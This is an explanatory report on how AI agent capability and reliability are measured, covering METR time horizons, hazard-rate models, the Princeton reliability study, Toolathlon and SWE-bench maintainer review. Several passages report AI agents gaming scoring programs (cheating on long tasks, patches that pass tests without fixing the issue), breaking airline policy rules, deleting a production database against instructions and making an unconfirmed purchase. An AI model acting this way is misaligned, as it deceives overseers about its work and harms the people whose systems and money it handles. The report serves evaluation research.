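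According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but they can grow at different rates from one release to the next. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by 1.4. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the factors were 1.5 and 2.7. Over both steps together, the two horizons grew almost equally, by factors of about 3.6 and 3.8.

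A longer comparison suggests that the 80% horizon has grown slightly more slowly than the 50% horizon. On the original task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. From that model to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled about 4.2 times and the 80% horizon about 3.6 times. But the two models were measured on different suites, and the upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is more than six times the lower end. METR's claim holds as an approximation, and these figures show no sign that the gap is closing.

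Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that the unusually large ratio between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is partly noise. METR estimates a separate slope, b, for each model. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one slope shared by all 26 AI models, which predicted results on held-out tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio of the two horizons is the same for every model.

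A constant ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would mean that higher reliability arrives after a delay. At a ratio of six, both horizons have to double about 2.6 times before the 80% horizon reaches the length where the 50% horizon started. If horizons double every four months, the best models would complete four-fifths of five-hour tasks about ten months after they first complete half of them.

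Statisticians disagree about how accurate the 80% figures are. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that they are about ten times too long. Moss's statistical model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to one picked at random. The two horizons match at 50%, but at 80% hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, which makes the random-task horizon shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random one.

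Two people who work with METR replied that its curve already comes close to the random-task meaning, because METR fits it to every run on every task. Moss withdrew the claim that METR was measuring the average task. One of the two who replied, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had included too much noise from tasks whose human times were only estimates. By one recollection, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

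An employer should care about the random-task meaning of the 80% horizon. Competing estimates of it range from about a tenth of METR's figure to about twice that figure. The 50% horizon depends less on these choices.

### Hazard rates and the 99% horizon

For work such as paying invoices, one failure in five is too many. Estimating a horizon at 99% success requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one, borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life:

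p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, 25% at twice that length and 12.5% at three times. The reasoning is the same as in Sinha and colleagues' formula for tasks with many steps, but with length measured in human minutes instead of steps.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more general curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

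p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the constant-hazard model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. The consistency across models persuaded Ord; a better fit alone would not have, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

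The table of horizons supports the change. A constant hazard implies a 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but all six models have a higher ratio. Setting k = 0.6 raises the predicted ratio to 6.6. Hamilton found that k had changed little as models improved, which fits METR's view that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates.

For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the three values of k give these task lengths:

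| Success rate | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (AI models) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 24 h | 38 h | 78 h |
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3.9 h | 1.8 h | 34 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 s | 0.5 s |

The calculation for the 99% row starts with log₂(1/0.99), which is 0.0145. Under constant hazard, the horizon is 0.0145 of 12 hours, or about 10 minutes. With k = 0.6, the fraction is 0.0145 raised to the power 1/0.6, or 0.00086, which gives a horizon of 37 seconds.

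In the top row, humans do better on very long tasks than AI models with the same 50% horizon. The half-second at the bottom right is too short for any meaningful task, which shows how far the curve extends beyond the measured data.

METR's data cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works, because the scoring program checks only the finished result and does not record when a run went wrong. The falling hazard comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce it. Suppose an agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, with equal numbers of both. Its overall hazard is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. GPT-5 always completes some tasks and always fails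 others, which makes this explanation plausible.

The time horizon at a 99% success rate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton found that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, and he considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

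Even with METR's own curve, estimates of the 99% horizon vary widely with the steepness assumed. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about six minutes using the steepness implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, about two minutes using Claude Opus 4.5's, and about 20 seconds using Opus 4.6's.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a much larger task suite. An agent would need about 300 independent successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 99%. METR has 228 tasks of all lengths, and repeated runs of one task are poor substitutes for new tasks because they usually give the same result. METR also says that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar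 trend, but nobody has tested this.

### How fast horizons have grown

The original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the 2026 suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR fits an exponential trend and rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But the data would not show an approaching slowdown. Moss fitted four curves to the results up to GPT-5.2: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth towards a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. Models reach a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 on average with steady growth, in November 2027 with one of the accelerating curves, and almost never with the curve that levels off.

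Equal multiples on METR's chart may also represent unequal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which improved predictions on held-out tasks according to all 12 measures. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects AI models from the GPT-4 period. The three statistical models they compared give nearly the same results for the strongest AI models, but the curve could also have flat or steep stretches for longer tasks.

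### Above 16 hours

METR considers any Time Horizon 1.1 measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Estimating the 50% point requires some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When a model starts solving these too, little is left to limit the estimate from above, which is why the upper ends of the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are so high. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has stressed that the results are "extremely noisy".

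This is a measurement ceiling, and adding long tasks raises it. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The human times are a weak point, though, because METR measured them for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cheating makes results on long tasks even harder to interpret. An agent can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

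For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating determined the whole result. In June 2026 METR calculated three values for its 50% horizon:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---:|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 h |
| Leave them out | about 71 h |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 h |

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program, which is no use to someone who needs the work done. Leaving out cheating runs favours the model if it cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail. Counting them as failures is closest to what a client would experience, but it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating.

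### Longer tasks and real research work

METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the old 16-hour limit came from the test rather than the models.

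Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. This is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

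METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than humans only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People were cheaper at larger budgets on this task, though METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

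Developers' own records allow a comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

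In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from such records that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale give 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Even the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

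OpenAI's figures also provide a rough test of whether the 50% and 80% horizons grow together outside a benchmark. If each time band is represented by its logarithmic midpoint, METR's equation gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Agents would then have improved much more at completing long tasks half the time than at completing short ones reliably. The slower growth is only suggestive, because the curve is fitted to just two time bands and both 80% values lie far below the shorter one. Using the fuller records, Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

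## The Princeton reliability study: the same agent, run again

Of two agents that each complete 70% of their tasks, one may fail on the same 30% every time and the other on a different 30% each time. METR could give both the same time horizon, but an employer can delegate more safely to the first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference and several others that an average success rate hides. Their February preprint from Princeton University covered 14 models. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

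### Two benchmarks, five runs

GAIA tests a general assistant with questions that are easy to understand but take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading files and running code. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 of these questions, each with one short correct answer.

τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's written policy. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 contain errors such as a wrong answer key, so the main results use the other 26.

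Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero on models that had this setting. Some variation remained, for instance from rounding differences on busy servers.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations and typos. They also made tools return the same facts in another format, such as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00, and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

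### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from the way engineers assess aircraft, reactors and railways, and defined twelve metrics for them.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The result is 1 if every run ends the same way, even if every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The agent's score is the average of these results over all tasks. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions and costs between runs. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order.

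Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. For reworded instructions,

prompt robustness = min(A′ / A, 1)

where A is accuracy with the original wording and A′ is accuracy with the new wording. A fall from 60% to 48% gives 0.8.

Predictability is whether the agent knows when it is likely to be wrong:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.81 on a task it fails and 0.01 on a task it completes.

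Safety, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do:

safety = 1 − v × w

v is the share of tasks with a violation, such as a wrong charge or a skipped identity check. w is the average severity of the worst violation in those tasks, counting 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks with an average severity of 0.70, which gives 0.55, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page lists violations in 5% of tasks with an average severity of 0.63, which gives 0.97. The newer model broke rules far less often, but its violations were almost as serious. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these scores too.

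The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average that included it could stay high despite a rare disaster.

### At least one success, or success every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

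Two agents can both average 70% over five runs in different ways. Agent A has a 70% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five | 99.8% | 70% |
| Five successes in five | 16.8% | 70% |
| Expected outcome consistency | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Agent A's consistency would be 0.16 over very many runs. With only five, the runs sometimes agree by luck, which raises the expected score to 0.33.

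Real agents fall between the two. Sierra, which developed τ-bench, reported in 2024 that agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and about 25% when they had to complete the same task eight times in a row. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would complete a task eight times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so these agents were much closer to B.

A mistake in the study's first consistency formula makes it possible to work out more about recent agents' results. The formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent's score was just the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers have since corrected it, but Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* still contains scores that fit the old version. One agent there had 83.1% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.77, or 20 tasks out of 26. These two numbers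 imply that the agent passed all five runs on 17 to 20 tasks and at least one run on 23 to 26, so its all-five rate was 65% to 77% and its any-five rate was 88% to 100%.

### Accuracy against reliability since 2024

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages each agent's results over the two benchmarks. In late November 2026 it gave these figures for the extremes:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
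|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Least accurate agent | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Most accurate agent | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Most reliable agent | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The most accurate agent scores 63 points higher on accuracy than the least accurate one, and 0.16 higher on reliability. About four-fifths of the reliability difference comes from predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

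The two scales are hard to compare, however. The least accurate agent fails five out of six tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, so reliability has much less room to improve. Accuracy closed 76% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 52%, so reliability still lags, but by less than it does in the raw scores.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise a similar doubt in *New Paper*, a post about their preprint. They note that a straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't believe this forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

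The conference version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University, all four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models and slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. For this version, the researchers also closed several leaks that had let agents find GAIA answers in a file stored beside the task or on public websites. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026.

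### Structured service and open-ended assistance

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku completed 20.5% of tasks with a reliability of 0.70, and GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, completed 60.3% with a reliability of 0.81. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* table, two agents with accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2% both have a reliability of 0.82.

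One likely reason is that an airline agent has only a few permitted actions, so a misreading can do only limited damage. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can start a different web search, and later steps can compound the error. This fits the results for reworded instructions, where most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench but several lost a lot on GAIA.

Structure did not help agents judge their own work. Discrimination measures this ability as the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 equal to chance. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was unrelated to which tasks they had completed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. On GAIA, most agents could tell their successes from their failures to some degree, though the newest were not the best at it.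 The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57 for discrimination, the lowest of all 15.

### Whether the metrics are independent of accuracy

Across the tracker's 15 agents, reliability and accuracy correlate at about 0.92, although the preprint describes its metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". By dimension, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Part of the link is built into the formulas, and developers may also have improved several things at once.

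An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability also rises from 0.20 to 0.80, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from the ones it fails.

Something close to this happened on τ-bench. Calibration, which is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.73 for GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent on this benchmark. If these two were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence was their accuracy plus the gap, or about 88% for both. GPT-5.2 would then be better calibrated because it succeeded more often, not because it was less confident. Not every model is overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

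Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent with average accuracy a scores at least (2a − 1)² over the same runs. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.64 at 90%, and it also rises as accuracy falls below 50%. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, fails so regularly that it scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the most accurate agent.

Robustness has no such minimum, but the test of tool failures was mild. In the published code, 20% of tool calls initially fail. The software then retries up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. About 10% of faults remain after all three retries, so the agent sees an error in roughly 2% of its calls. Near-perfect scores on this metric are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

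Since higher accuracy raises much of the reliability score automatically, the improvement in reliability beyond what accuracy explains must be even smaller than the reported one, which strengthens the study's main finding. But the same link weakens the claim that capability gains alone will not make agents reliable, because an accurate enough agent would score well on these metrics without any special effort to make it reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent. They reply that today's agents are far from perfect, and that for high-stakes unsupervised work, accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering as a separate property.

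Two benchmarks are too few for a general claim about agents. The study has only 191 tasks, and on τ-bench a single task is worth almost four percentage points. It also uses only one harness per benchmark. According to Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on a different benchmark, CORE-Bench, after a change of harness. The reliability scores may therefore partly reflect the software around the models. Reliability also improves at different rates on GAIA and τ-bench, so a third benchmark could change the average considerably.

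### Chance departures from a known route

A larger set of repeated runs comes from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks in 32 applications. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), the independent researcher Wilson Lee analysed three runs of each task by 22 models. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded in every run, 65.0% failed in every run and 22.5% had mixed results.

Wilson Lee argues that many failures happen when an agent that can do a task drifts by chance from the usual route to the solution, which he calls the canonical path. For each task, he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by the same family of models. He then measured each run's overlap with this list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. If the list holds a spreadsheet reader, a database query and an email sender, a run that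 uses all three plus a web search has an overlap of 3/4, or 0.75.

Comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task rules out the model and the task's difficulty as explanations for the different outcomes. In the mixed pairings, average overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a chance of success 5 percentage points higher. There was no clear gap in the first half of the runs. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

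The causal claim assumes that the randomness in each run is unrelated to how the run would turn out. That is plausible for the random numbers themselves, but they affect everything the agent does, including how it reads a document, whereas a coin toss in a drug trial decides only who gets the drug. If an agent misreads a figure, it may call unusual tools while trying to make sense of the result, and then fail because of the misreading. In that case, forcing the agent back to the usual tools would not help.

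The gap appears late, which suggests another problem. If a task requires an email and the agent stops before sending it, the run fails and its overlap drops at the same moment, so the missing tool is part of the failure itself. An agent may also try other tools to recover when a run is already going wrong. Wilson Lee concedes that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both higher overlap and success, and proposes an experiment that would split runs partway through and steer one branch back to the usual tools. Until someone does this, the evidence shows that departures from the usual tools accompany failure, but not how much of it they cause.

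The study also explains fewer failures than "many" suggests. Only about 15% of failed runs come from mixed pairings. The rest come from pairings that failed all three times, though some of those would probably succeed occasionally with more attempts.

Wilson Lee estimates, but did not test, that restarting the lowest-overlap third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The average success rate in mixed pairings is about 49%, so an ordinary second attempt that ignores the route might deliver half of that gain. A real monitor would also need several earlier successes on the same task to identify the usual route, and it could not identify mixed pairings in advance.

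### Retries, checks and human review

When an agent succeeds in at least one of several attempts, the task gets done only if something can recognise the correct result. With a perfect check and up to five attempts, Agent A completes 99.8% of its tasks and Agent B still completes 70%, so Agent A is more useful despite being inconsistent. Without a check, majority voting can help if the answers are easy to compare. Assuming independent runs, the majority of five is right 84% of the time for Agent A, but voting does not improve Agent B's success rate.

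Retries can do harm when the check is imperfect. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and a random 20% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, each agent gets wrong work accepted on 6% of tasks. With up to five attempts, this rises to about 8% for Agent A and 20% for Agent B, because B keeps submitting wrong answers to the tasks it can never do, and each one has another chance of being accepted. A firm that retries should therefore limit the number of attempts and give a person the tasks that still fail.

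Retries also require that a failed attempt leaves no trace. An airline that has refunded the wrong amount cannot simply run the agent again.

Human review works best when reviewers know which results to check. A firm with a record of Agent B's past results could send 30% of tasks to staff and trust the rest. With Agent A, staff would have to check everything, which may take up most of the time the agent saves. Agents could narrow the search by flagging their own doubtful results, but the τ-bench results show that most cannot yet do this reliably. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a second AI agent used as a monitor may share the first one's weaknesses.

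The Princeton researchers suggest that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions before using them. Agents that act directly need to be checked before they act. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade such changes. A few months earlier, a journalist had asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without asking for confirmation, which OpenAI required before any purchase.

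## SWE-bench: patches that pass the tests and are not merged

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, grades an agent's code with automated tests, which can't check everything programmers look for when they review code. Because its tasks come from real software projects, METR could ask people who run those projects whether they would accept the same code.

### Fixing an issue so that hidden tests pass

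*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an "issue". Someone answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. From about 90,000 pull requests, the researchers kept 2,294 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

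The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch, a set of edits to that code, without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests of existing features still pass.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024 the best agents solved 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. In one, a user had reported that a setting in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had no effect. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

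OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task. A serious objection from any one of the three was enough to remove a task, and this rule removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

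On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In spring 2026, Steel.dev listed Claude Mythos at 93.9%. Part of the long-term rise comes from better harnesses. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study with four active maintainers of open-source projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainer reviewing each patch either accepted it or requested changes.

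The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR attributes the 32% rejection rate to noise in human judgement and corrects for it by dividing every model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets a corrected rate of 50%.

After this correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average benchmark score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after correction. Maintainers would thus reject about 61% of passing patches, or 42% after correction, which METR describes as "roughly half".

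The correction assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the corrected merge rates are too high. But some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which were already in their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the corrected rates for AI too low.

Differences in taste over the final touches do not seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' corrected scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests.

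METR also converted the results into time horizons, using earlier estimates of how long each task would take a developer:

| Model | Passing patches, out of 95 issues | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
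| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, so by the rule of thumb of one doubling for every five points, its horizon should be 16 times as long. It is about ten times as long if success means passing the tests, but no longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's if success means that maintainers accept the patch. These horizons are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. They are not enough to establish that GPT-5 brought no improvement, but the apparent return on general capability depends heavily on whether the work is judged by tests or by maintainers.

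### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches fixed the reported problem but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. A third group of patches did not properly fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed from model to model. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests and did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many issues on which the older model had failed the tests now had patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Claude models', which explains why it had a shorter horizon than Claude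 Opus 4 by the maintainers' standard despite passing the tests on one more issue.

A wrong patch can pass if the tests are too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run some of the changed code from tests that run it but check the result only superficially. For example, if the code should sort dates and every date in the test falls in the same year, a patch that ignores the year will pass. *SWE-ABS* looks for such gaps by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adding tests that catch them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines wrong patches of this kind from three leading coding tools on SWE-bench Verified.

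### How much work a passing patch leaves

METR had compared automated and human grading once before, in a smaller study with larger code changes. The human patches in that study, *Research Update* (2025), changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the merge study. METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters.

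The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches in full, including documentation, formatting and the tests the agent wrote, and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, one still had a fault in its core function, three lacked proper documentation and all four included inadequate tests.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable. The original developers took about 1.3 hours per issue, so a patch that no maintainer would merge could still save up to two-thirds of that time. The estimate is rough because it comes from four patches and from reviewers who did not work on the projects. It also leaves out the time a developer spends finding the faults and discarding failed attempts.

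Each agent in the merge study submitted one patch and had no chance to revise it, whereas human contributors usually receive comments and try again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated checks they normally use. However, METR made the review more lenient by telling them to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in every passing patch in 2025.

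The patches also came from a single harness. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly after it upgraded that harness in February 2026, too late for the study to use the new version. The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025.

### Whether merge rates are rising

METR fitted one straight line to the benchmark scores and another to the corrected merge rates. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference could be due to chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than scores. METR considers the evidence for a widening gap weak.

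METR's lines still show merge rates rising by about 18 corrected points a year. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, disputes this rise. Its author fitted several curves to four of the five models at a time and used each curve to predict the fifth. A flat line had an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a flat line with one early step and 0.0129 for METR's rising line. The author concluded that language models had not become better programmers for over a year.

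The two errors are too close to support that conclusion. Their square roots show that the flat line typically misses by about 10 percentage points and the rising one by about 11. With 95 issues per model, chance alone can move a corrected merge rate by about 12 points in either direction. The five models also came from different product lines, so they don't form a clean sequence. The data are consistent with both no progress and substantial progress.

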